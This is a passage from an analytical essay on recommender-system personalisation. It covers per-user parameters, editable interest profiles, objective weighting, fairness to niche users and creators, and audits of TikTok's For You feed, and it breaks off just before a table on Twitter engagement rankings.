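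The design can choose four components from 32 in 35,960 ways, even before it weights them and adds the eight numbers, so calling this "sorting people into groups" would be misleading. Most of the benefit came from choosing suitable components. Without the eight numbers, accuracy on the classification task in the table was 63.4%, and it fell to 49.7% when the system chose from a random selection of components. Adding the eight numbers raised the 63.4% by only about one percentage point. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) similarly infers a compact description of each user from a few interactions and uses it to adjust shared parameters.

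This is good evidence that shared parts can produce individual results, but the tasks involved labelling, rating and writing text, not ranking a feed. The averages also don't show how people with unusual tastes fared.

Some designs sort people into groups. In *Personas within Parameters*, Thakur, Agrawal and Mukund (2025) wanted to simulate how people rate films, so that companies could test recommender systems without real users. They judged that an adapter for every user would need too many parameters, so they divided 200 users into four "personas" and trained one adapter for each. The persona adapters had a typical error of 1.17 points on a five-point scale. A single adapter for everyone had an error of 1.34 when trained on about 2,100 examples and 1.15 when trained on about 5,200. The larger training set makes the last figure hard to compare, so the study doesn't establish that the four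 persona adapters predict ratings better than a single adapter.

Another option is to keep a model on the user's device, but this mainly changes who holds the data. In Slokom and Bellogin's trial, viewing histories stayed on people's devices, but everyone still received the same shared model. A device could also store some parameters used only for its owner. Eight numbers of the kind Sui and colleagues use take up only 16 bytes, so storage would not be a problem.

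### Profiles that users can read and edit

More parameters wouldn't answer Cheney-Lippold's complaint that people can't see or choose the categories that define them, but written profiles come closer. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built at Meta for Instagram's Your Algorithm controls. A language model reads a selection of someone's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words, such as "painting". The system keeps an interest only if it finds enough supporting events in that person's history. The user can then add or remove interests, and these edits take priority over anything the system infers later.

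In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. In 41% of rejections, users had viewed such content without being personally interested in it, and in another 29% their interest had been temporary. A hidden profile could have contained the same mistakes, and users would have had no way to find them.

The edits also affect the feed. On the day people added new interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them. Many would have received one anyway. In a randomised experiment, removing all special handling of added interests lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points. Users more often liked videos that matched their declared interests than other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%), but spent 10% less time on them. This comparison wasn't randomised, so the videos may have differed in other ways.

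The profile can also miss unusual interests. When Guo and colleagues required three supporting events for each interest instead of none, the share of listed interests that matched a reference profile rose from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of reference interests that were listed fell from 46.2% to 28.7%. If Ana has watched only two videos about bookbinding, a strict rule will leave it out, however much she loves it. She can add it herself, since added interests don't need supporting events.

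Profiles can be readable without being less accurate. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) revisits a 2024 study in which Ramos and colleagues claimed that written profiles can predict people's choices at least as well as the reviews they summarise. *SteerEval* (2026) notes that earlier research largely assumed that editing a profile has the intended effect, and offers a way to test this.

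Written profiles give people control over part of the information the system holds about them. Meta shows users only some of the interests it infers, and the ranking models also use information that users can't read. Editing interests doesn't change how much a comment or a minute of viewing counts.

### Objective weights for each user

Engineers still often set the weight of each objective by hand. *SurvEval* (2026), for example, uses a manually weighted sum of separate estimates for measures such as clicks and watch time. In *GRADE* (2025), Hong, Wang and colleagues object that a single set of weights can't adapt to what each person is trying to do. Their system sets the weights separately for each user and search in the shopping section of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app.

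Suppose Ana searches for headphones. Pair A scores 0.9 for predicted clicks and 0.3 for predicted purchases, while Pair B scores 0.5 and 0.6. The table shows how different weights change the order.

| Ana's situation | Weight on clicks | Weight on purchases | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Ready to buy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

GRADE sets four weights, for clicks, purchases, orders and sales value, which always add up to 1. A neural network proposes them based on the user's profile, past behaviour and search. During training, the system tries 20 variations of the weights for the same search, ranks the products with each variation and compares the rankings with what the user clicked and bought. It then adjusts the network towards the variations that did better than average.

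GRADE replaced a formula that already varied the weights somewhat between groups of users. In a two-week live test, GRADE raised the click rate by 0.60% and orders by 1.78%. *SaFRO* (2026) applies the same idea to short-video search, with upper and lower bounds on each weight so that no single objective dominates.

This goes further than X's largely fixed weights. But finding the right weights is harder than predicting a click, because a log records whether Ana clicked on something but not how much she thinks a click should matter. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025) accordingly lists the choice of training signal among the main problems in personalising the weights.

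In GRADE, Kuaishou supplies that signal. It rewards the system for ranking well on clicks, purchases, orders and sales, and gives an extra reward when the weight on orders stays high relative to the others. Ana's weights may differ from Ben's, but the system sets both to meet goals that Kuaishou chose.

### When the total decides

Kuaishou's tests also illustrate the claim about totals. A simpler version of GRADE, without the extra reward for keeping the weight on orders high, raised clicks by 1.04% but lowered sales value by 0.46%. The deployed version raised clicks by less but raised sales value by 0.52%, although Hong and colleagues don't report that this change was statistically significant. *UniFormer* (2026) reports a seven-day test of a new model for Kuaishou's video feed on 5% of the traffic, using measures such as time in the app, watch time and likes. Watch time rose by 0.73% in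 the main app and 1.11% in a lighter version, but an overall increase can hide a loss for some users.

Suppose a platform has 100 users, 90 with typical tastes and 10 with unusual ones, and has to choose between two designs.

| | Design X | Design Y |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for each of the 90 typical users | 10 | 9.5 |
| Minutes for each of the 10 other users | 2 | 6 |
| Total minutes | 920 | 915 |

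A company that maximises the total chooses X. Each typical user gains half a minute compared with Y, and each of the other ten loses four minutes, so the gains add up to 45 minutes and the losses to 40. The choice also depends on how many people share the unusual tastes. With 12 such users instead of ten, the totals would be 904 for X and 908 for Y, and the company would choose Y, which is better for those users.

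A reasonable defence of using the total is that it counts every user's minutes equally, while any other rule favours some users over others. If the minutes measured real benefit, someone could argue that 920 minutes of benefit are better than 915. But a company that calls its feed personal has promised something to each user, and X does very little for ten of them.

A company could use a different rule without giving up numerical tests. For example, it could set a minimum of five minutes per user, which only Y meets. Or it could add up the logarithms of the minutes, so that doubling one person's time counts as much as doubling another's. Design X then scores 214.2 and Y scores 220.5. Both rules require the company to look at how results vary among users, not just at the average.

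Maximising the total isn't always bad for people with unusual tastes. If the company in the example could give X to the typical users and Y to the other ten, the total would be 960 minutes, more than with either design alone. A company that wants the highest total therefore has a reason to personalise further, as long as it can tell the two groups apart at reasonable cost. The conflict arises when everyone has to share something, such as a limited model, a set of weights or an engineering budget.

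This limits what the claim about totals proves. Ana counts only as part of the total when the company chooses between designs, but her feed may still suit her well. She has no assurance that it will keep suiting her if serving her becomes expensive.

### How people with unusual tastes fare

Much of the research on this problem concerns popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items too often. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) reviews evidence that the quality of recommendations varies with people's tastes, language, gender and age. Creators of less popular work lose audiences and income and may leave the platform, which gives people who like such work less to choose from.

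*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) used music, film and anime data to compare three groups of users, divided by how much they liked popular items. In all three fields, the algorithms recommended popular items more often. In the film and anime data, the users who cared least about popularity had the greatest increase in the popularity of their recommendations relative to their past choices. The music data didn't follow this pattern, possibly because people listen to the same songs repeatedly.

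A simulation in *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) produced a similar inequality. With a single recommender, users with niche tastes got much less value than mainstream users, and so did the one provider of niche content. A simulation can't establish how large the gap is on a real platform, but it shows that the gap can arise without anyone intending it.

Serving these users better doesn't have to make recommendations worse for everyone else. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found that, in three standard datasets, more users than expected were both very active and preferred niche items, and that their data were especially valuable for improving recommendations for mainstream and niche users alike. It therefore proposes giving these users' choices more weight in training. A company that did this would move away from the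 trade-off in the 100-user example.

### Users who correct a recommender together

Users can also try to fix the problem themselves. A recommender learns about each person from other people, so mainstream users can improve its recommendations for a minority. Fedorova and colleagues drew inspiration from TikTok campaigns in which readers encouraged each other to engage with books by marginalised authors.

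In the earlier example, the niche film's pattern had a strength of 15.8, below the limit of 17. Suppose 30 of the 90 mainstream users agree to give the film 2 points instead of 0. This raises the strength of the weaker pattern to 18.0, so the model can learn it. The ten niche users get the film they want, and nobody's recommendations get worse. The 30 volunteers still get the hit because they rate it 5 and the niche film only 2. But if the volunteers gave the niche film 6 points, the system would recommend it to them as well.

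The researchers prove that this works under certain conditions and give a procedure for finding a suitable rating when one exists. They also show that the platform can benefit. Its recommendations become more accurate, which helps if it measures success by accuracy. If it measures success by engagement, the volunteers' extra activity counts in its favour, even though they may think of it as a protest.

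The researchers tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and review books. They trained a language model on people's past reading to recommend young-adult books published in 2015. The model mostly recommended popular books, even to readers who preferred niche ones. The researchers then altered the data as if 80% of the mainstream readers had joined a campaign for ten niche books. Each added one of the books, along with older books by one, three or seven of the niche books' authors. The campaign could significantly improve recommendations for the niche readers it was meant to help, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

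Real campaigns rarely involve anything like 80% of mainstream users, so the experiment shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. The volunteers also need to know which tastes the system is missing and how strongly to respond. But in the researchers' online survey of 100 people who use platforms with recommendations, 32 said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided something to influence other people's feeds. Bots and organised groups can use the same method to promote or bury content for their own purposes.

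In the film example, ten users who rate honestly are too few for the system to learn their tastes. Critics can fairly point out that these users have to rely on other users' goodwill or exaggerate their own preferences.

### Duties to people other than the user

In *Personalization, Fairness and Post-Userism*, Burke raises a different objection, that even a system that served each user perfectly could treat other people badly. Burke's main example is a recruiter who uses a site that recommends job candidates. The recruiter clicks on men slightly more often, perhaps without noticing, so the site shows more men. The recruiter then has more men to click on, and the system counts those clicks as further evidence of a preference. This looks like successful personalisation, but qualified women lose the chance of a job.

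Burke draws on "post-userism", Baumer and Brubaker's idea that designers should look beyond the individual user. In the recruiter's case, this could mean deliberately limiting personalisation by requiring every list to include a minimum share of candidates from different groups, even if the recruiter's past clicks suggest a different mix.

A music streaming service might want new artists to receive 10% of its recommendations. If Ana enjoys unfamiliar music and Ben doesn't, the service could give new artists 20% of Ana's recommendations and none of Ben's. The artists would get their share, and both listeners would get music that suited them. This is harder in recruitment, because only one employer can hire a given candidate, and a recruiter who hears about a strong candidate early has an advantage.

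Burke's argument also applies to fairness between users. For example, women are less likely to click on job advertisements that ask for a "rock star programmer", for reasons unrelated to their ability to do the job. A site that learns from those clicks may stop showing women jobs they could do well. If the site corrects for this by showing a desirable job to more women, some men may see that job less often.

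People who hold any of the earlier views can accept that recommenders have duties to others and still care about personalisation. A taxi driver takes passengers where they want to go but has to stop at red lights to protect everyone else on the road. Similarly, a site could require fair lists of candidates and then rank the candidates for each recruiter within that rule. The rule might also serve recruiters' endorsed goals, since most would say they want the best candidate, not simply more men.

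This reply concedes Burke's main point, that serving the user can't be the only aim. A company could also abuse it by presenting its own commercial interests as duties to creators or society. Burke notes that businesses have long included such interests in their recommendations while saying their only motive is to benefit users. Burke therefore wants companies to be open about whose interests a system serves and about any fairness rules that affect its results.

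How much users would lose is uncertain. Burke cites early research by Mehrotra and colleagues suggesting that, in some applications, recommendations can become both fairer to creators and better for users. Where that isn't possible, Burke suggests that companies consider how the loss of accuracy is divided among users. For example, if a music service promoted new artists only to the ten listeners with unusual tastes, the whole loss of accuracy would fall on the people it already served worst.

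## How audits measure personalisation and what they find on TikTok

Critics say that feeds sort people into groups, while companies call every feed unique. Part of this disagreement is about facts that no single user can check. Ana sees only her own feed, and TikTok doesn't publish what it shows everyone else. Researchers therefore audit the platform from outside by comparing what it shows to different accounts. (European Union law separately requires audits of the largest platforms.) Researchers have often audited TikTok because its main feed, For You, depends much less on whom people follow than the feeds of older social networks do.

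Auditors can see which videos an account receives and, in some studies, what the account did beforehand, so they can test whether a feed responds to one person's data. They can't test whether everyone shares the same objective weights, because they can't see those weights or the ranking scores.

### Overlap, baselines and links to earlier behaviour

The simplest measure is the overlap between two feeds. Auditors often calculate it with the Jaccard index:

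overlap = items in both feeds / different items across the two feeds

Suppose Ana and Ben each see ten videos, and four of them are the same. Together they have seen 16 different videos, so the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. Suppose researchers also set up two accounts with the same age, location and behaviour, and these share six of their ten videos, an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. Because these accounts are identical, their feeds differ only by chance, for example because the system tries out new videos on randomly chosen people. Chance also affects Ana's and Ben's feeds, so only the gap between 0.43 and 0.25 can be put down to personalisation.

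Chance accounts for much of the difference between TikTok feeds. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) ran pairs of identical accounts that only scrolled, and the posts in their feeds still differed by 66% to 70%. A 70% difference between Ana's and Ben's feeds would therefore not by itself show that TikTok had treated them differently.

Auditors can also compare a feed with a non-personalised baseline, which is what the system shows an account it knows little or nothing about. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a test of TikTok's "Not Interested" button, used baseline accounts that skipped every video within two seconds. These accounts let the researchers measure how many cooking videos, for example, TikTok shows someone who has never watched one. Even this baseline isn't completely free of personal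 data, because TikTok can tell roughly where the account is. Boeker and Urman found that location affected the feed strongly, and more than language did.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, uses this kind of baseline for each interest. It takes the share of an account's ads that match its interest and subtracts the share of ads on that topic seen by accounts of the same age with other interests. If 30% of the ads shown to a teenage gamer are about gaming, compared with 12% for teenagers with other interests, the profiling effect is 18 percentage points. Without the subtraction, a topic that is common across TikTok, such as beauty, would look like a sign of profiling.

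Audits can also check, for each video in a person's feed, whether anything they did earlier could explain it. This requires a record of what they did.

### How much of the feed follows known interests

EU data-protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used records that 347 TikTok users obtained this way and donated to researchers. The records covered 9.2 million views of 4.9 million videos. The paper's main result is based on the first thousand videos seen by each of the 220 users who had seen at least that many.

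They labelled each video "exploit" if it followed the person's known interests and "explore" if it didn't. A video counted as exploit if it met any of seven conditions. For example, it might come from the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, share a hashtag with one of those 50 that the person had liked or watched to the end, or share a hashtag with any video the person had ever saved as a favourite. A link to an account the person followed also counted.

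The exploit fraction is the share of recent videos with the exploit label:

exploit fraction = exploit videos among the last 50 / 50

If 27 of Ana's last 50 videos are linked to something she did earlier, her exploit fraction is 0.54. The average across the 220 people was slightly over 0.5 and stayed fairly steady after the first hundred videos.

Some of these links are accidental, since two unrelated videos can share a hashtag. To estimate how many, Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled the videos among users, so that Ana's tenth video might go to Ben and Ben's to someone else. About 20% of the videos in these shuffled feeds still got the exploit label. Subtracting 20% from 50% gives 30%, so they conclude that TikTok follows people's interests in 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos.

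Subtraction probably removes too much, because a video that TikTok did pick for Ana can't also be an accidental match. Suppose a share p of the videos are personalised, all of these get the exploit label, and 20% of the rest get it by accident. Then

p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5

which gives p = 0.375, or about 38%. This depends on the baseline too. The researchers also ran five automated accounts that watched, liked and followed at random, and 31% of their videos got the exploit label. With 0.31 in place of 0.2, p falls to about 28%. But that baseline may be too high, because TikTok may have personalised these accounts' feeds in response to their random likes.

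The exploit fraction also varied widely between people, averaging 0.74 among the 40 people with the highest fractions and 0.31 among the 40 with the lowest. The time span is short as well. Donors in a later study saw an average of 332 videos a day, so a thousand videos would be about three days of use at that rate.

Vombatkere and colleagues also wanted to know whether an exploit video was specific to the person who received it. Their personalisation score puts the video at the same position in everyone else's feed and counts how often it would get the same label:

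personalisation score = 1 − k/m

Here m is the number of users and k is the number of other users for whom the video would get the same label. If a jazz clip gets the exploit label in Ana's feed and would also get it in 33 of the other feeds, its score is 1 − 33/220, or 0.85. Exploit videos averaged 0.83 and explore videos 0.08.

The high score is limited evidence that TikTok picked the exploit videos for the people who saw them, though the researchers take it as a sign that it did. If a video has a 20% chance of matching another person's history by accident, an accidental match in Ana's feed would also score about 0.80. The comparison with the scrambled feeds is better evidence, because it shows that real feeds contain far more links than chance would produce.

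### What shared hashtags can miss

Most of these labels rely on hashtags, which are an unreliable guide to a video's topic. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, found two videos tagged #reddye, one about dyeing hair and the other about food colouring. A rule based on hashtags would link them, but it would miss the link between two jazz videos if one was tagged #saxophone and the other #livemusic. People also often leave hashtags out, misspell them or add misleading ones.

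The result can also depend on how strictly researchers compare hashtags. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) compared accounts in the United States with accounts in other countries. When they measured the share of hashtags that two videos had in common, similarity was 25% to 38% among the US accounts and mostly about a tenth of that across countries. When they instead counted two videos as similar if a single hashtag matched, even partly, as "cat" matches "cutecat", similarity was 80% to 90% among the US accounts and around 65% across countries. Location therefore appears to have a much smaller effect on the looser measure.

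Masood and colleagues sorted 2.65 million videos from the records of 100 donors into 100 topics, using an AI model that processes pictures and sound instead of relying on hashtags. To check the topics, they showed 22 people two sets of videos, one from a single topic and one from different topics. Participants picked out the single-topic set 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

On an average day, TikTok showed each donor videos from about 52 topics, but donors spent half their time on five of them. About four of those five topics changed from one day to the next, and over roughly six months a donor's top five topics accounted for about 22% of their time. An audit of Ana's feed could therefore find it narrow over one evening but broad over six months.

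The same records show that donors saw less popular videos as time went on, which Masood and colleagues interpret as TikTok tailoring the feed more closely. But in Mosnar and colleagues' tests, the average popularity of videos fell by 70% from start to end for accounts that watched videos on chosen interests for longer, and by 64% for control accounts that showed no such interest. A drop in popularity is therefore good evidence of personalisation only if it is larger than the drop in a control account.

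### Which signals change the feed

Donated records can show that a video resembles something Ana liked, but not that her like caused it to appear. To test for causes, researchers use sock-puppet accounts, which they run themselves under a fixed script. In the summer of 2021, Boeker and Urman ran such accounts in pairs. Both scrolled through the same number of posts, but one also followed creators, liked posts or watched some videos for longer. If the two feeds differed more than those of identical accounts, the extra action was probably the reason.

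Following a creator had the largest effect. Liking videos and watching them for longer had similar, smaller effects, and the paper is inconsistent about which came second. Boeker and Urman thought the influence of watch time was a problem for users, because they can take back a like or unfollow an account but can't "unwatch" a video.

When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the experiment in early 2025, watching had the strongest effect. Playing a video four times had a much larger effect than playing it once or twice. TikTok may have changed its system in the meantime, but it may also have failed to register many of the likes and follows. The data the researchers requested from TikTok for their own accounts included almost complete viewing histories but lacked most of the likes and follows. These were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website. If TikTok never registered the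 likes, the experiment can't show how much they matter.

About 36% of the videos in Mosnar and colleagues' tests matched the interests assigned to the test accounts. This falls within Vombatkere and colleagues' range, but the interests included hashtags as broad as "fun", "love" and "food", so many of the matching videos would probably have appeared in anyone's feed.

Vombatkere and colleagues also found in the donated records that people with the highest exploit fractions liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for people with the lowest. Accounts they followed supplied 30% of their videos, compared with 2% for the lowest group. This comparison is partly circular because a video gets the exploit label if it resembles one the person liked, so people who like more videos will tend to have more exploit videos even if TikTok ignores their likes.

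Masood and colleagues compared the videos donors saw just before and just after liking a video. The videos after the like were less similar to the liked video than the ones before it. This contradicts the common belief that a like immediately brings more of the same, though likes may still have a gradual effect.

### What happens when an account follows a polarising topic

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 sock-puppet accounts in the United States to test whether TikTok treats an interest in climate change much like an interest in politics, as it would if it simply followed people's interests. Each account in the main test searched for one of four topics and watched 25 videos that took a particular side. It then scrolled through its For You feed for about an hour a day for 15 days.

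The researchers used a language model to check whether each video matched the account's topic and side, based on the video's description and a transcript of its sound. If it matched, the account watched the whole video, liked it and bookmarked it. The accounts did the same with cooking videos, which served as a neutral topic, and skipped everything else after a second or two. On videos the researchers had labelled by hand, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time.

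The table shows how many videos on their own topic the accounts received. Each topic had eight accounts, four for each side.

| Topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 |
| Vaccination | 126 | 1 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 |
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 |

For the accounts interested in politics, political videos soon made up 60% to 80% of the feed and stayed at that level. For those interested in climate change or vaccines, cooking videos took over the feed, although the accounts had not searched for them. In a separate group of 32 accounts that started with 25 cooking videos and 25 on a polarising topic, cooking dominated whatever the other topic was.

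The process may partly reinforce itself, because an account can only like a climate video if TikTok shows it one, while every cooking video gives it another chance to show an interest in cooking. Popularity may matter too, but Pecher and colleagues doubt that it is the whole explanation, because hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about US politics. They suggest that TikTok may treat topics prone to misinformation differently. Holding back anti-vaccine videos could protect people, but the accounts that supported action on climate change also lost videos on their topic, and a real user with that interest could reasonably say that the feed didn't reflect it.

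The results also varied by side:

- **US politics.** Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw mostly videos from their own side, in similar numbers.
- **Flat earth.** Accounts that had watched flat-earth claims mostly got more of them. Accounts that had watched debunking videos saw only about eight videos on the topic in 15 days, and they saw fewer debunking videos than the flat-earth accounts did.
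- **Vaccination.** Anti-vaccine accounts saw about two videos on the topic. Pro-vaccine accounts saw more, with no significant difference between the numbers for and against.

In January 2026 the researchers ran four more accounts that engaged equally with left-leaning and right-leaning politics. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), the political videos shown to these accounts began at about −0.7 and moved to about −0.8. If 0 means an even split, the left-leaning share rose from about 85% to 90%. Pecher and colleagues caution that events in the United States at the time may have affected which videos were popular.

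*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* found the opposite tilt during the 2024 election. Accounts that began with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts that began with Democratic ones. The two audits differ in timing and method, so they don't establish that TikTok changed its treatment of either party. Their different results are still a reason not to treat a finding from one month as a permanent feature of the system.

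Pecher and colleagues had no control accounts with no interest in any of the topics, so some of the 5,117 political videos may be ones any American user would have seen that September. The split by political side is better evidence of personalisation, because accounts in the same country at the same time saw opposite kinds of political video.

*ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) used AI to judge the videos themselves and found that feeds became more uniform when an account showed an interest in food or beauty. It found no evidence that feeds moved towards extreme content for accounts interested in war or mental health.

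### Whether TikTok's own explanations help

TikTok tells users why it recommended a particular video, but these explanations can be wrong, so audits are still needed. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared the explanations with what sock-puppet accounts had done. One account had never commented on anything, but TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos. The explanations also always included generic reasons, such as that a video was popular in the user's country.

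A recommendation can be personalised even if the reason given for it is false. TikTok might have picked the video because of similar videos in the account's viewing history, and then given the wrong reason. But false reasons mean that neither users nor auditors can rely on the explanations to learn what the system responded to. If Ana believed that her comments were filling her feed with arguments, she might stop commenting, even though the real cause was how long she watched.

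### Donated records and sock-puppet accounts

Donated records come from real people with jobs, moods and friends who send them videos, but researchers can't rerun Ana's week without her likes to see what would have changed. Donors also choose to take part, so they may not be typical. Vombatkere and colleagues also couldn't get details of about 800,000 of the 4.9 million videos because people had deleted them or made them private.

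With sock-puppet accounts, researchers can change one thing at a time, but the behaviour is artificial. Few people like and bookmark every video on a topic and skip everything else within two seconds. TikTok may also treat new or suspicious accounts differently. It banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards. Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *From Scroll to Sale*, had to drop the follow action from their experiment because TikTok blocked it on their device.

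Researchers are trying to combine the strengths of both methods. Sabri and colleagues used donated records to set how often their accounts liked, commented and shared. Kaplan and colleagues can clone an account by replaying its history to TikTok, so that two accounts with the same past can behave differently from then on. This comes close to rerunning Ana's week, although the history they copy is still scripted.

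Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, went further in auditing X by giving AI agents detailed personas based on census and political survey data and letting each agent decide how to react to posts. The study ran 1,120 accounts with 14 personas after the 2024 US election. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some presented a different age, gender or location to X. Keeping the instructions the same matters because a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old usually behave differently, so simply comparing their feeds can't show whether a platform is responding to their age or their behaviour.

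Changing these details had little effect on average across all the personas, but for individual personas the same change could raise or lower the amount of political or toxic content. An audit that reported only the average would have missed these effects. However, AI agents only imitate people, and they can't report whether a feed suited anyone.

### How feeds can differ and still suit nobody

Suppose Ana likes jazz, Ben likes cycling and Carla likes gardening. A faulty system shows Ana only gardening videos, Ben only jazz and Carla only cycling. Their feeds don't overlap or resemble a list of popular videos. If the system makes the same mistake every time, a copy of Ana's account would get gardening videos too, so an auditor couldn't attribute the differences between feeds to chance. By these measures the feeds are highly personalised, even though none of the three users gets videos they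 like.

Checking for links to Ana's earlier behaviour would expose the fault at first, because she has never shown an interest in gardening. But if she gets only gardening videos, she will probably watch some of them to the end. After that, new gardening videos will share a hashtag with one she finished, and Vombatkere and colleagues' method will label them as following her interests.

A feed can also pass every test and still fail to serve the goals its user endorses. Ana wishes she didn't watch the late-night clips and Ben is glad to have them, but an auditor would get the same result for both.

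Researchers have to ask people to find out whether a feed suits them. In Masood and colleagues' study, 68 TikTok users browsed their own feeds in two ten-minute sessions and rated each session. They rated the content slightly higher when its mix of topics was less like their past viewing. This suggests that a feed can match someone's history more closely without pleasing them more.

In one of the two sessions, the researchers secretly removed some of the videos at random. Removing 5% made no detectable difference, but when they removed 30%, the average engagement rating among the online participants fell from 5.26 to 4.79 out of 7. TikTok's selection and order therefore seem to matter to users, although ten minutes at a laptop may not reflect how people normally use the app.

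A more direct test would be to swap Ana's and Ben's feeds without telling them and ask each of them to rate both. If Ana liked Ben's feed as much as her own, the differences between the feeds would benefit her little, even if an audit found them to be large.

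## Whether engagement shows what a person wants

An audit can show that Ana's feed follows her behaviour, but such a feed helps her only if her behaviour reflects what she wants. Most platforms assume it does, and economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. A platform that relies on it could show her posts she doesn't want, or far too many of the posts she does want.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

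In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest empties the bowl and the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from how many crisps the guest ate.

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model in which each person has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead and bears the consequences, including the loss of anything else the person could have done with the time. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, much as the philosophers of endorsed wants do. They also assume that the platform wants to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay, so any harm in the model comes from misreading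 users rather than from pursuing profit.

The user sees one item after another, and four numbers determine how the visit goes:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **W** is what the time spent on an item would be worth elsewhere.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

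At first the reflective self is interested, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items, and gains v − W from each. Then it has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps going for an average of p/(1 − p) more items. Each of these costs W and brings no benefit. Over the whole visit:

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It knows roughly how visits turn out, and stays away if it expects the net value of a visit to be negative.

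Suppose an item is worth 2 to Ana while she is interested, and the time she spends on it would be worth 1 to her elsewhere. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its content.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

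Content that holds Ana's interest doubles both the length and the value of her visits. Moreish content lengthens her visits almost as much but removes nine-tenths of their value. A company that measured only the length of visits would count both changes as successes. If it then raised the moreishness parameter p from 0.90 to 0.92, Ana would stop visiting altogether, and the company would have had no warning because her visits had been getting longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero.

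Moreish content isn't always bad, because the qualities that make it moreish can also make it more enjoyable. Suppose the value of an item rises steadily from 2 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 1. The net value of Ana's visit then rises from 10 to about 22 when p reaches 0.78, falls back to 10 at 0.95, and reaches zero at about 0.97. Her visits get longer throughout, so engagement is a good guide to her interests until p reaches 0.78 and a bad one after that.

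The model explains how a long visit can be worth little, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because it doesn't estimate p for any real platform. It also assumes that people correctly judge what a visit will be worth to them on average.

### Two feeds and the value of a minute

A simpler example makes the same point without probabilities. Ana spends 60 minutes on Feed A, and each minute is worth 0.2 to her. She spends 20 minutes on Feed B, and each minute is worth 0.8. She could otherwise spend the time on something worth 0.5 a minute.

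Feed X: 60 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −18

Feed Y: 20 × (0.8 − 0.5) = +6

Feed X gets three times as much engagement as feed Y and leaves Ana worse off. A platform would record the 60 and 20 minutes but none of the other numbers. The value of her alternative also changes with her circumstances. If she were waiting for a delayed train and her best alternative were worth only 0.1 a minute, feed X would yield +6 and feed Y +14.

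Ana wouldn't open feed X again if she could foresee a loss of 18, but real visits vary. Suppose that out of every five visits to an app, four go like feed Y and one goes like feed X. She gains 24 and loses 18, so she has good reason to keep coming back. In the platform's engagement data, she would look like a loyal user, and the visit that left her worse off would look like her best.

### Asking Twitter users about each tweet

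Researchers can more easily test whether engagement picks the right posts, because they can ask people about them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

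Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If it was political, they judged how partisan it was and whether it was hostile to the other side. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Some people took part more than once, and the study collected 1,730 pairs of feeds in total.

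The researchers later built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want them, then kept the ten with the most points. The table compares both rankings with the chronological feed, in standard deviations (a measure of how much scores normally vary).

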